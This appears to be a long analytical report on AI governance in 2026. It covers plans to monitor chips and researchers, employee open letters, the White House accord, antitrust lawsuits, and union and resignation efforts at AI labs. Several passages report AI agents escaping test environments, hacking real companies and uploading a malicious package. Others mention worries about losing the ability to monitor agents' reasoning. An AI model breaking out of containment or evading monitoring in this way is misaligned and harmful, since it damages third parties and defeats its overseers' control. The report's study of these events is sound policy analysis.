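A report might also fail to trigger an inspection. Under the draft, a surprise inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Countries that have banned chemical weapons can demand surprise inspections of one another that the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. Still, a government that blocked an inspection after a credible report would give its rival a strong reason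 to suspect a violation.

### New specialists and countries outside the agreement

A list of today's researchers would soon be out of date because universities could continue to offer ordinary machine learning courses under the proposed ban on teaching, which covers only prohibited research. About 4.8 million people have already taken one popular online course. If inspectors had to watch 10,000 people instead of 5,000 and the number of violators stayed at 10, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 15% to 8%.

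A course does not teach someone to manage a training run on thousands of chips, and under the agreement nobody could gain that experience legally. The number of people with recent frontier experience would probably fall as former specialists retired or changed fields. This argument is good for today's methods but weaker for a new approach that needs little computing, because a clever newcomer might discover it without having worked at a frontier company.

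Inspectors would have no right to interview anyone in countries outside the agreement. The *International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a third country might need a couple of years to catch up. Among the NeurIPS authors whose careers the Carnegie Endowment traced, about a quarter worked outside the United States and China, so other countries would have some researchers to start with.

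The drafters expect most countries to join, partly because members could buy AI chips that others could not. For countries that refused, MIRI's announcement of the draft mentions economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the agreement would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities being used to develop superintelligence. Such threats might deter a country from building a large data centre, but they are poorly suited to stopping a few researchers with ordinary computers, because governments might have trouble finding them and could hardly justify bombing a university.

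### Privacy and scientific freedom

Governments could use a system for tracking AI researchers to control them for other reasons. The drafters accept this risk but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who think someone may soon build superintelligence. It also offers little reassurance to a researcher in a country that already restricts foreign travel by its AI specialists. The draft suggests narrow legal powers and transparency about their use, but other countries would find it hard to correct a government that ignored these limits at home.

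Restrictions on publishing might also break American law. Under a 1946 act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would be harder to defend, since far more people do it and much of it has peaceful uses.

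The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a rival proposal called *AI 2040* in July 2026. It also seeks to delay superintelligence and depends on a deal between the United States and China, but it would require AI companies to make their ideas public. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader argued for severe penalties for spreading new AI methods, because researchers might otherwise discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but he was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them and could reduce the harm.

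Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also favours openness, on the grounds that people could learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Publishing a company's research makes it easier for outsiders to check its safety claims, but also for a secret project to copy its work. Keeping research secret could also allow covert projects. Another reader in the discussion observed that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without telling the other.

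### Chips or people

Chips are easier to monitor than people. An inspector can count them, and a large cluster needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A camera in a data centre also intrudes much less on privacy than a file on a researcher's career. MIRI itself proposes to control AI mainly through hardware because software is much harder to monitor. Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of the rival plan that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

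Monitoring chips also has drawbacks. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, lawful research and military programmes at the same time. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run could learn how a company organises its work or how quickly a country could expand its military computing. A government that feared this would limit what inspectors could see, which would give its rival more reason to doubt the results.

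Early research can also escape limits designed for large training runs. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so chip inspectors would miss many early experiments. Interviews or whistleblowers might be the only way to learn of them.

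Small experiments are often not enough, however, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands. Researchers who want to improve a frontier model eventually have to test their ideas on larger clusters, which are easier to detect. A violator might still do this in a secret data centre, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes the prospects of such projects as very uncertain.

It is therefore most useful to monitor both chips and researchers, with chip inspections as the main check on large training runs and insiders as the main source of information about small experiments. Monitoring researchers will become less useful if AI agents take over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer specialists who could report it, though it would still need chips to run the agents.

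## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development. The signatories did not name any specific tools, but these might include inspections of chips and researchers, such as those MIRI proposed.

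The letter's signatories were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. A company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, so the signatories wanted to prepare a way to slow everyone down together before it was needed.

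The signatories asked only for preparations for a slowdown, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some journalists reported the letter as a demand for an immediate slowdown. Gold (2026) wrote for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development.

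Some signatories had serious doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees want AI development to slow down.

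### Who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The signatories describe themselves as employees of frontier AI companies, but they use that term broadly. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, a London start-up, among their employers, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* adds Microsoft and the French company Mistral. SmarterX, an AI education firm, counts nearly a dozen employers.

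The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later thezvi counted 1,224, and by early August the software developer and blogger Willison gave the total as 1,324. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by launch day, so the organisers must have collected most of the names before publishing the letter.

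Of the first 20 people listed on the letter's website, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, three at Meta, three at OpenAI, one at the OpenAI Foundation and one at Thinking Machines. They included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and people outside the technical staff, such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The website puts prominent people first, so these 20 are not a fair sample of the 1,324 signatories.

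It is unclear how the organisers checked that signatories worked where they claimed to. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has organised several open letters on AI, confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration that they signed. An email check can be strong evidence of employment if it requires a company address, but is very weak evidence if it accepts a private one. Someone would soon have noticed a false entry for a chief scientist, but perhaps not one for a junior engineer.

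### What share of the workforce signed

The share of AI company staff who signed could be about 5% to 26%, depending on which group the signatures are compared with.

| Comparison group | Size | 1,324 signatures as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of the leading companies, as the *International Agreement* estimated in 2025 | 5,000 | 26% |
| Technical staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by the later estimate | 8,900 to 11,700 | 11% to 15% |
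| Headcount of those three companies | About 15,800 | 8% |
| An assumed headcount that leaves room for other companies | 25,000 | 5% |

None of these percentages is a true participation rate, because the signatories and the comparison groups are different populations. The 1,324 signatories came from nearly a dozen companies, while the second and third rows cover only three. About 7.5% of the three companies' employees signed if a tenth of the signatories worked elsewhere, and about 5.6% if a third did. The 26% figure is the most misleading, because it divides signatories in all kinds of jobs by an outdated estimate of technical staff. The headcounts also come from different months of 2026.

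A proper participation rate would require a count of signatories by company and role, and staff numbers for the same day. Even then, it would not measure opinion, because some employees may never have seen the letter and others may have agreed with it but feared the effect on their careers. It would also not distinguish employees who refused to sign because they wanted a stronger demand from those who wanted no demand at all.

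If the core researchers number only a few hundred, every one of them could have signed and the overall share would still be about 8%. The signatures of several chief scientists are therefore better evidence of support at the top of the field than the percentages. None of the signatories promised to stop any research, whereas the eleven biologists behind the Berg letter of 1974 gave up much more by signing, because they promised to postpone their own experiments.

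### Whether the letter caused what followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" if it became fast enough. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold's report appeared. The endorsements are the letter's clearest effects because they responded directly to it, but they required no sacrifice from the companies.

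Another likely cause of later events was a security breach that OpenAI had revealed a week before the letter. Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day the letter appeared, he said in a podcast interview that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. He was talking about the breach, so he might well have said the same without the letter.

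On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with a three-point plan for "pacing the frontier", a phrase close to the letter's title. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports his warning that large groups of AI agents outside human control might take over the internet, possibly within six months. Amodei may have taken his wording from the letter and gained confidence from it that others would agree. But he had also signed the letter, so the same beliefs may have led him to sign it and to write the essay.

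Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would let outside evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. An evaluator with that access could follow a model's training and read internal test results, while an outsider usually sees only the finished product. Such access could become one of the governance tools the signatories wanted, although they did not mention evaluators.

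On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, independent outside audits, and a board committee to receive the results. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

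Little in the accord's text suggests that the letter influenced it. One of the accord's aims is to prevent AI systems from hacking other systems unintentionally, which suggests a response to the summer's breaches. The accord does not set up an international effort or provide any way to slow development, and its four commitments would not stop a company from doubling the speed of its research.

In mid-October the Center for AI Safety still described the embedded evaluators as something the companies had said they would introduce. It is unclear whether any evaluator has started work with the promised access, or whether all six signatories of the accord have set up their board committees. Some commitments should be easy to check. Anthropic, for example, now has public shareholders, so it has to disclose its main board committees. Access is harder to check, because a company could admit an evaluator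 but withhold the most important results. A report that the evaluator wrote and the company could not edit would be much better evidence of access than an announcement of the evaluator's name.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company then gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. The companies' public support for a slowdown does not solve this, because each still gains by breaking its word.

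A serious accident could change these payoffs. If it reduced the gain from racing alone to 2 points, each company would do best by copying the other, and credible assurance that the other would slow down might be enough to make both slow down. Frédéric Joliot lacked that assurance about other physicists in 1939. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that people in the field know their colleagues share the concern. This could help companies that would slow down if others did, but it would not stop one that would rather race alone.

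An enforceable agreement would be more reliable, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with fewer or worse products. Suppose two companies plan to release better models in March. If one decides on its own to wait until September, its customers can switch to the other, but if both agree to wait, customers can only buy older models for another six months.

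On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July letter, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

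The letter is weak evidence of an illegal agreement because its signatories asked a government to act and made no promises about their companies' products. American courts generally protect joint requests to the government, even when competitors make them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to each company slowing down on its own.

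The executives' exchange in September is a better basis for the lawsuit, because the heads of competing companies publicly supported a plan to coordinate. But agreeing that slower progress would be safer is different from agreeing on a release date or a limit on computing power. Amodei had also written that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions, which suggests he did not think the companies already had a deal. To win, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that the companies did more than make these public statements.

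Under the accord, the six companies are to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this provision could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted and might be the most important part of the document. It probably offers less protection than a waiver would. Meetings about safe testing would not necessarily allow the companies to discuss how fast to develop their models. A voluntary accord also cannot change federal law, and customers could still sue even if federal prosecutors chose not to.

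The small number of leading companies makes an agreement easier to negotiate but also gives the agreement more power over the market, which increases the antitrust risk. The biologists of 1974 did not have this problem because they had no paying customers. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of the antitrust risk, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

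### The 2023 pause letter and the October 2026 letter

Two other open letters came mainly from people outside the companies that would have to act.

| Letter | Main signatories | Number | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Technologists, academics and business figures | More than 500 at launch | Pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,324 by early August | US support for tools to slow automated AI development |
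| October 2026 | University scientists | 499 by 19 October | Keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet by default |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. According to Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause*, the pause would have covered GPT-5, which OpenAI was then developing. The signatories included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Elon Musk, who founded xAI that year.

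The earlier campaign for an AI pause attracted a lot of attention but had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. A pause would have required each company to give up months of progress without knowing whether its competitors would do the same. The 2026 signatories asked for much less, and a recent breach helped their case. Their warmer reception therefore doesn't prove that employees are more persuasive than outsiders.

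In October 2026, scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, later counted 499. The signatories included Russell and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit for *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the authors wrote the letter because models were breaking out of their test environments.

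They recommended that organisations initially air-gap any model capable of cyberattacks, keeping it on systems with no internet connection. An international body would set standards for models that need wider access and keep a record of failures, which would eventually become public.

Air-gapping would probably have prevented some of the breaches. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in software connected to their test environment. InfoCom reports that an Anthropic partner had left the test environment online by mistake. A review of more than 141,000 test runs found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems.

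A company can adopt air-gapping without waiting for its competitors or worrying about antitrust law. But developers also need to know how a model behaves with internet access, and customers want models that can browse websites and use online services. The scientists acknowledged these drawbacks by proposing air-gapping as a starting point and asking for separate standards for connected models. Their limited demand may be more likely to succeed than the pause proposed in 2023, but companies will decide whether to adopt it.

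Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, did not sign the October letter. According to the Russian article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he described the breaches as engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to human survival. His objection does not undermine the main recommendation, since the scientists also blamed poor cybersecurity and did not claim that the breaches threatened human survival. Better isolation is a sensible response to an engineering failure. The article also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, objected that the EU's AI Act already provides enough protection.

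LeCun's wider views are a more serious challenge to the July letter. In 2025 he called today's language models overrated and a technological dead end. If he is right, they are unlikely to automate AI research, and there would be little need for tools to slow that automation. He also accused Amodei of being "intellectually dishonest" for warning about dangerous AI while building it. That may be a fair criticism of Amodei's conduct, but it doesn't affect whether his warnings are correct.

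Zuckerberg's position is less clear. He signed the White House accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, but he was not among the executives named in the lawsuit as agreeing with Amodei's plan. A company leader can support shared safety checks and still want to decide alone how fast to work. Meta AI's chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk went further and signed the July letter.

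## Unions, refusals and resignations at AI companies

An employee risks little by signing an open letter, and the company can ignore it. Some AI staff have gone further by trying to form a union, refusing work or resigning. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as the staff's representatives. If they succeed, theirs will be the first union at a frontier AI company, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

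### The vote at Google DeepMind

The 98% vote is weak evidence of what the whole office thinks. Recognition would cover about 1,000 employees, but only those who had already joined the CWU voted. The union's announcement gave neither their number nor the turnout, so 98% could mean 49 of 50 people or 784 of 800. The date is also uncertain, since Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* puts the vote in April and the union puts it in May.

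The organisers objected mainly to military uses of their work. Google had just agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, and to restore the promise it dropped in 2025 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

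Google's management turned down the request for union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides then had 20 working days, which they could extend, to reach a deal. If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise them (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)).

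As of 1 December, the staff as a whole had not voted. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the office, which she puts at 1,200 people, is due to vote soon, and that the union will win if yes votes outnumber no votes. The organisers hope that more than half the office will take part. If 601 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, or about a quarter of the office.

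The union could also lose. In November, the British staff of Rockstar Games, the company behind *Grand Theft Auto*, voted by 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's staff had a different employer and different issues, but their vote suggests that union members may not be typical of their colleagues.

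### What the union could bargain over

DeepMind argues that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law is somewhat broader. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, lists disciplinary matters and the "allocation of work or duties" among the subjects that a collective agreement can cover. A right to refuse a project on moral grounds could count as allocation of work, though a demand that Google cancel a government contract fits much less easily.

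The company's argument also depends on how the union gains recognition. An employer can agree to bargain over any subject on the list, but recognition imposed by law covers only limited purposes. Even a generous agreement would be hard to enforce, because most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only". If Google broke one, the union's last resort would be industrial action.

DeepMind staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue their other duties. Customers would notice nothing at first, since the existing models would keep running. The pressure on Google would build over months as its models fell behind its competitors', so the strike would work only if many staff kept it up for that long.

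### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them.

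His colleagues had been saying much the same in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote. Several AI employees then spoke out under their own names. One was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Staff also urged their executives to pause development.

In the same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that Saturday Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had some influence, though it may only have hastened statements that both men were ready to make, since Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman had said in July that companies might have to slow down. Anthropic could easily spare one researcher out of several thousand employees, so Coxon's influence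 came from the publicity and from the colleagues who backed him while keeping their jobs.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identifies them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and says the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

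Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

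The three researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)).

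Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later claimed that the accusations "now seem to be false". He thinks OpenAI was angry about a leak and fired some people close to the leak to make a point. His essay gives no evidence for this, and it treats the accusation as one of leaking, whereas OpenAI publicly complained about how information was handled. The researchers' denials about The Information could be true even if they gave METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI could equally have used a minor breach as an excuse to remove critics. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with the denials.

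The dismissals may have made other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. They also removed a noticeable share of a small group. Stephen McAleese's 2025 count put OpenAI's technical safety research staff at 15 full-time equivalents. That number is probably too low, but if it were right, three people would be a fifth of the total.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Alexander argued in November 2026 that AI researchers should organise because they are hard to replace. Employers usually defeat a union by finding other people to do the work, but he thinks that if a dozen leading researchers threatened to leave, an AI company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it to.

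He adds that researchers have some legal protection even without a recognised union. By his account, the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions, protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, so an employer may not dismiss them for belonging to an organisation, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. The Act does protect employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", but it excludes supervisors. Senior researchers who run teams, who are among the hardest to replace, might therefore have no protection.

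The protection also depends on what the dispute is about. Alexander suggests that safety team staffing, whistleblower protection and the automation of researchers' own jobs count as workplace issues. He concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably does not, because it would harm everyone and not AI employees in particular. Researchers could still strike over it, but the company could fire them. Even in a protected strike, the company could hire replacements and keep them afterwards.

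Despite these gaps, he argues, companies would not dare to dismiss dozens of scarce researchers at once. The dismissals at OpenAI are some evidence against this, since the company accepted the loss of three specialists and several days of bad publicity, though three people are far fewer than dozens. Scarcity also protects only a minority of technology workers. According to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, companies had laid off more than 150,000 technology workers in 2026 by mid-June.

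Alexander's boldest suggestion is that employee groups could make deals across companies when antitrust law prevents executives from doing so. He imagines OpenAI ordering its staff to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and Altman telling them that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The employees then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. If so, neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead.

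Alexander says that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, but he admits that the deal in his example may be on the border of legality, especially if it looked like a disguised arrangement between the two chief executives. He writes that legally recognised unions have more antitrust protection but must keep more closely to workplace matters. Customers have already sued AI companies over a few public statements in favour of slowing down, so they might well sue over a deal between staff too. Alexander also accepts that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

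### Whether to stay or quit

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition aims to help employees act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people might be considering leaving, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

An employee who stays can see problems before outsiders do, argue against a decision before it is final, and join a strike later. If everyone who worries about safety resigns, the people left to make decisions will be those who worry least. But an employee who stays may also keep improving models they consider dangerous, and may end up outside the company anyway, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did.

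Quitting makes a person's warning more believable, because they give something up. It can also win concessions. Sofia Liguori, who used machine learning at DeepMind to help power grids run more efficiently, spent a year helping to organise the union. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. She resigned in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her saying staff "should have gone on strike this year". She also published DeepMind's employment contract, which includes a clause that bans researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to change the clause.

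Alexander says that people who want to leave or report wrongdoing should first talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice. Someone who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is easy to identify, and companies may check how often each employee opened a leaked document. He also says that employees can bargain by threatening to quit, which leaves the company a chance to give in, whereas resigning uses up their leverage at once.

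### How many researchers would have to refuse

Suppose that *n* core researchers are available to a project that needs at least *m* of them. If *r* refuse, *n* − *r* remain, and the project stops only when that number falls below *m*. The number of refusals must therefore satisfy

*r* > *n* − *m*.

If there are 500 core researchers, consistent with the claim that the group numbers a few hundred, and a project needs 200 of them, the project will be short of staff only if more than 300 refuse to work on it. If the company can bring in *h* suitable replacements, the number who refuse, *r*, must exceed *n* − *m* + *h*, where *n* is the number of core researchers and *m* is the number the project needs.

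| Replacements | Refusals needed | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 | 60% |
| 50 | 351 | 70% |
| 100 | 401 | 80% |
| 200 | No number is enough | – |

Replacing people who refuse to work on a project may not be very hard. One per cent of the technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is about 100 people, so companies would need to train only a small share of the engineers they already have. A refusal could still delay the project while those engineers learned the work.

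With several competing companies, even more researchers would have to refuse before frontier development stopped. Suppose that the 500 researchers work at five companies, 100 at each, and that a company needs 40 to build a frontier model. If 61 refuse at every company, or 305 in all, none can continue. But if the 305 are everyone at three companies and five people at a fourth, two companies can continue. Even when the refusals are spread evenly, 40 of the 195 willing researchers could move to the same company. To rule that out, more than 460 of the 500 would have to refuse.

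These numbers all apply only if one researcher can do another's job. If only ten people know how to keep a giant training run going and the company needs eight of them, three refusals are enough to stop it. This makes Alexander's dozen more plausible as a bargaining threat, if those twelve are hard to replace. DeepSeek released two more major models after its long-serving researcher Ruan Chong left, which suggests that such people may be rarer than their employers fear.

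The DeepMind union's 1,200 potential members are about a fifth of DeepMind's roughly 6,000 staff, so Google could move some of the disputed work to offices outside Britain. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also suggests that Google might slow its investment there because of the union.

### How much influence researchers have had

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, 2 October 2026) concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. Curi's clearest example is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers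 and other employees told her they had helped push the company in this direction.

People who campaigned for a change have a reason to take credit for it. OpenAI attributed its policy to what it saw in its own technology, and other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now expected anyway. The cancelled donation is better evidence of the researchers' influence than the bills are, because the researchers had objected to that particular group, but OpenAI gave up nothing by cancelling it. None of these examples shows researchers stopping a training run or the release of a profitable model.

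Google's record is discouraging for organisers. In 2018, thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019, but Palantir took it over, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2024, Google fired staff who had protested against a contract with Israel. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) puts the number at 28, and Lovely puts it at 50. In 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work, but Google agreed to do the work anyway.

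Money also weakens the threat to leave. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised salaries and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. After Anthropic went public, nearly every employee held shares worth more than $1 million. Some can now afford to resign, but a strike that delayed the next model could reduce the value of their shares.

AI employees have different demands. The DeepMind organisers want to keep AI out of certain wars, and one of them told Steinhorn that American researchers seem to care more about human extinction. Liguori thinks that talk of rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility for what they choose to do now. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI, and the company responded by letting them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. A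 researcher who would strike over one of these issues might not join a strike over another.

Alexander proposes that researchers unite over the automation of AI research, which threatens their jobs and could motivate even those who are not worried about safety. He urges them to organise soon, because he thinks AI systems could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

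## AI agents in the research workforce at Anthropic and OpenAI

At any moment in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it was running between five and six agents per employee. Headcounts don't include these agents. As agents take on more of the work, headcount becomes a poorer measure of how much research a company can do and how much of it the staff could stop by refusing to work.

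### How Anthropic rates its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

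Suppose a training run has slowed down. If an engineer tells Claude which records to read, checks its explanation and then asks for a particular repair, the task is at about AL3. If she asks Claude to find and fix the problem and reviews the finished repair, the task is at AL4. At AL5, Claude would notice the slowdown and fix it without her.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, so Claude did roughly two-thirds of the work under close direction. None of the work reached AL5.

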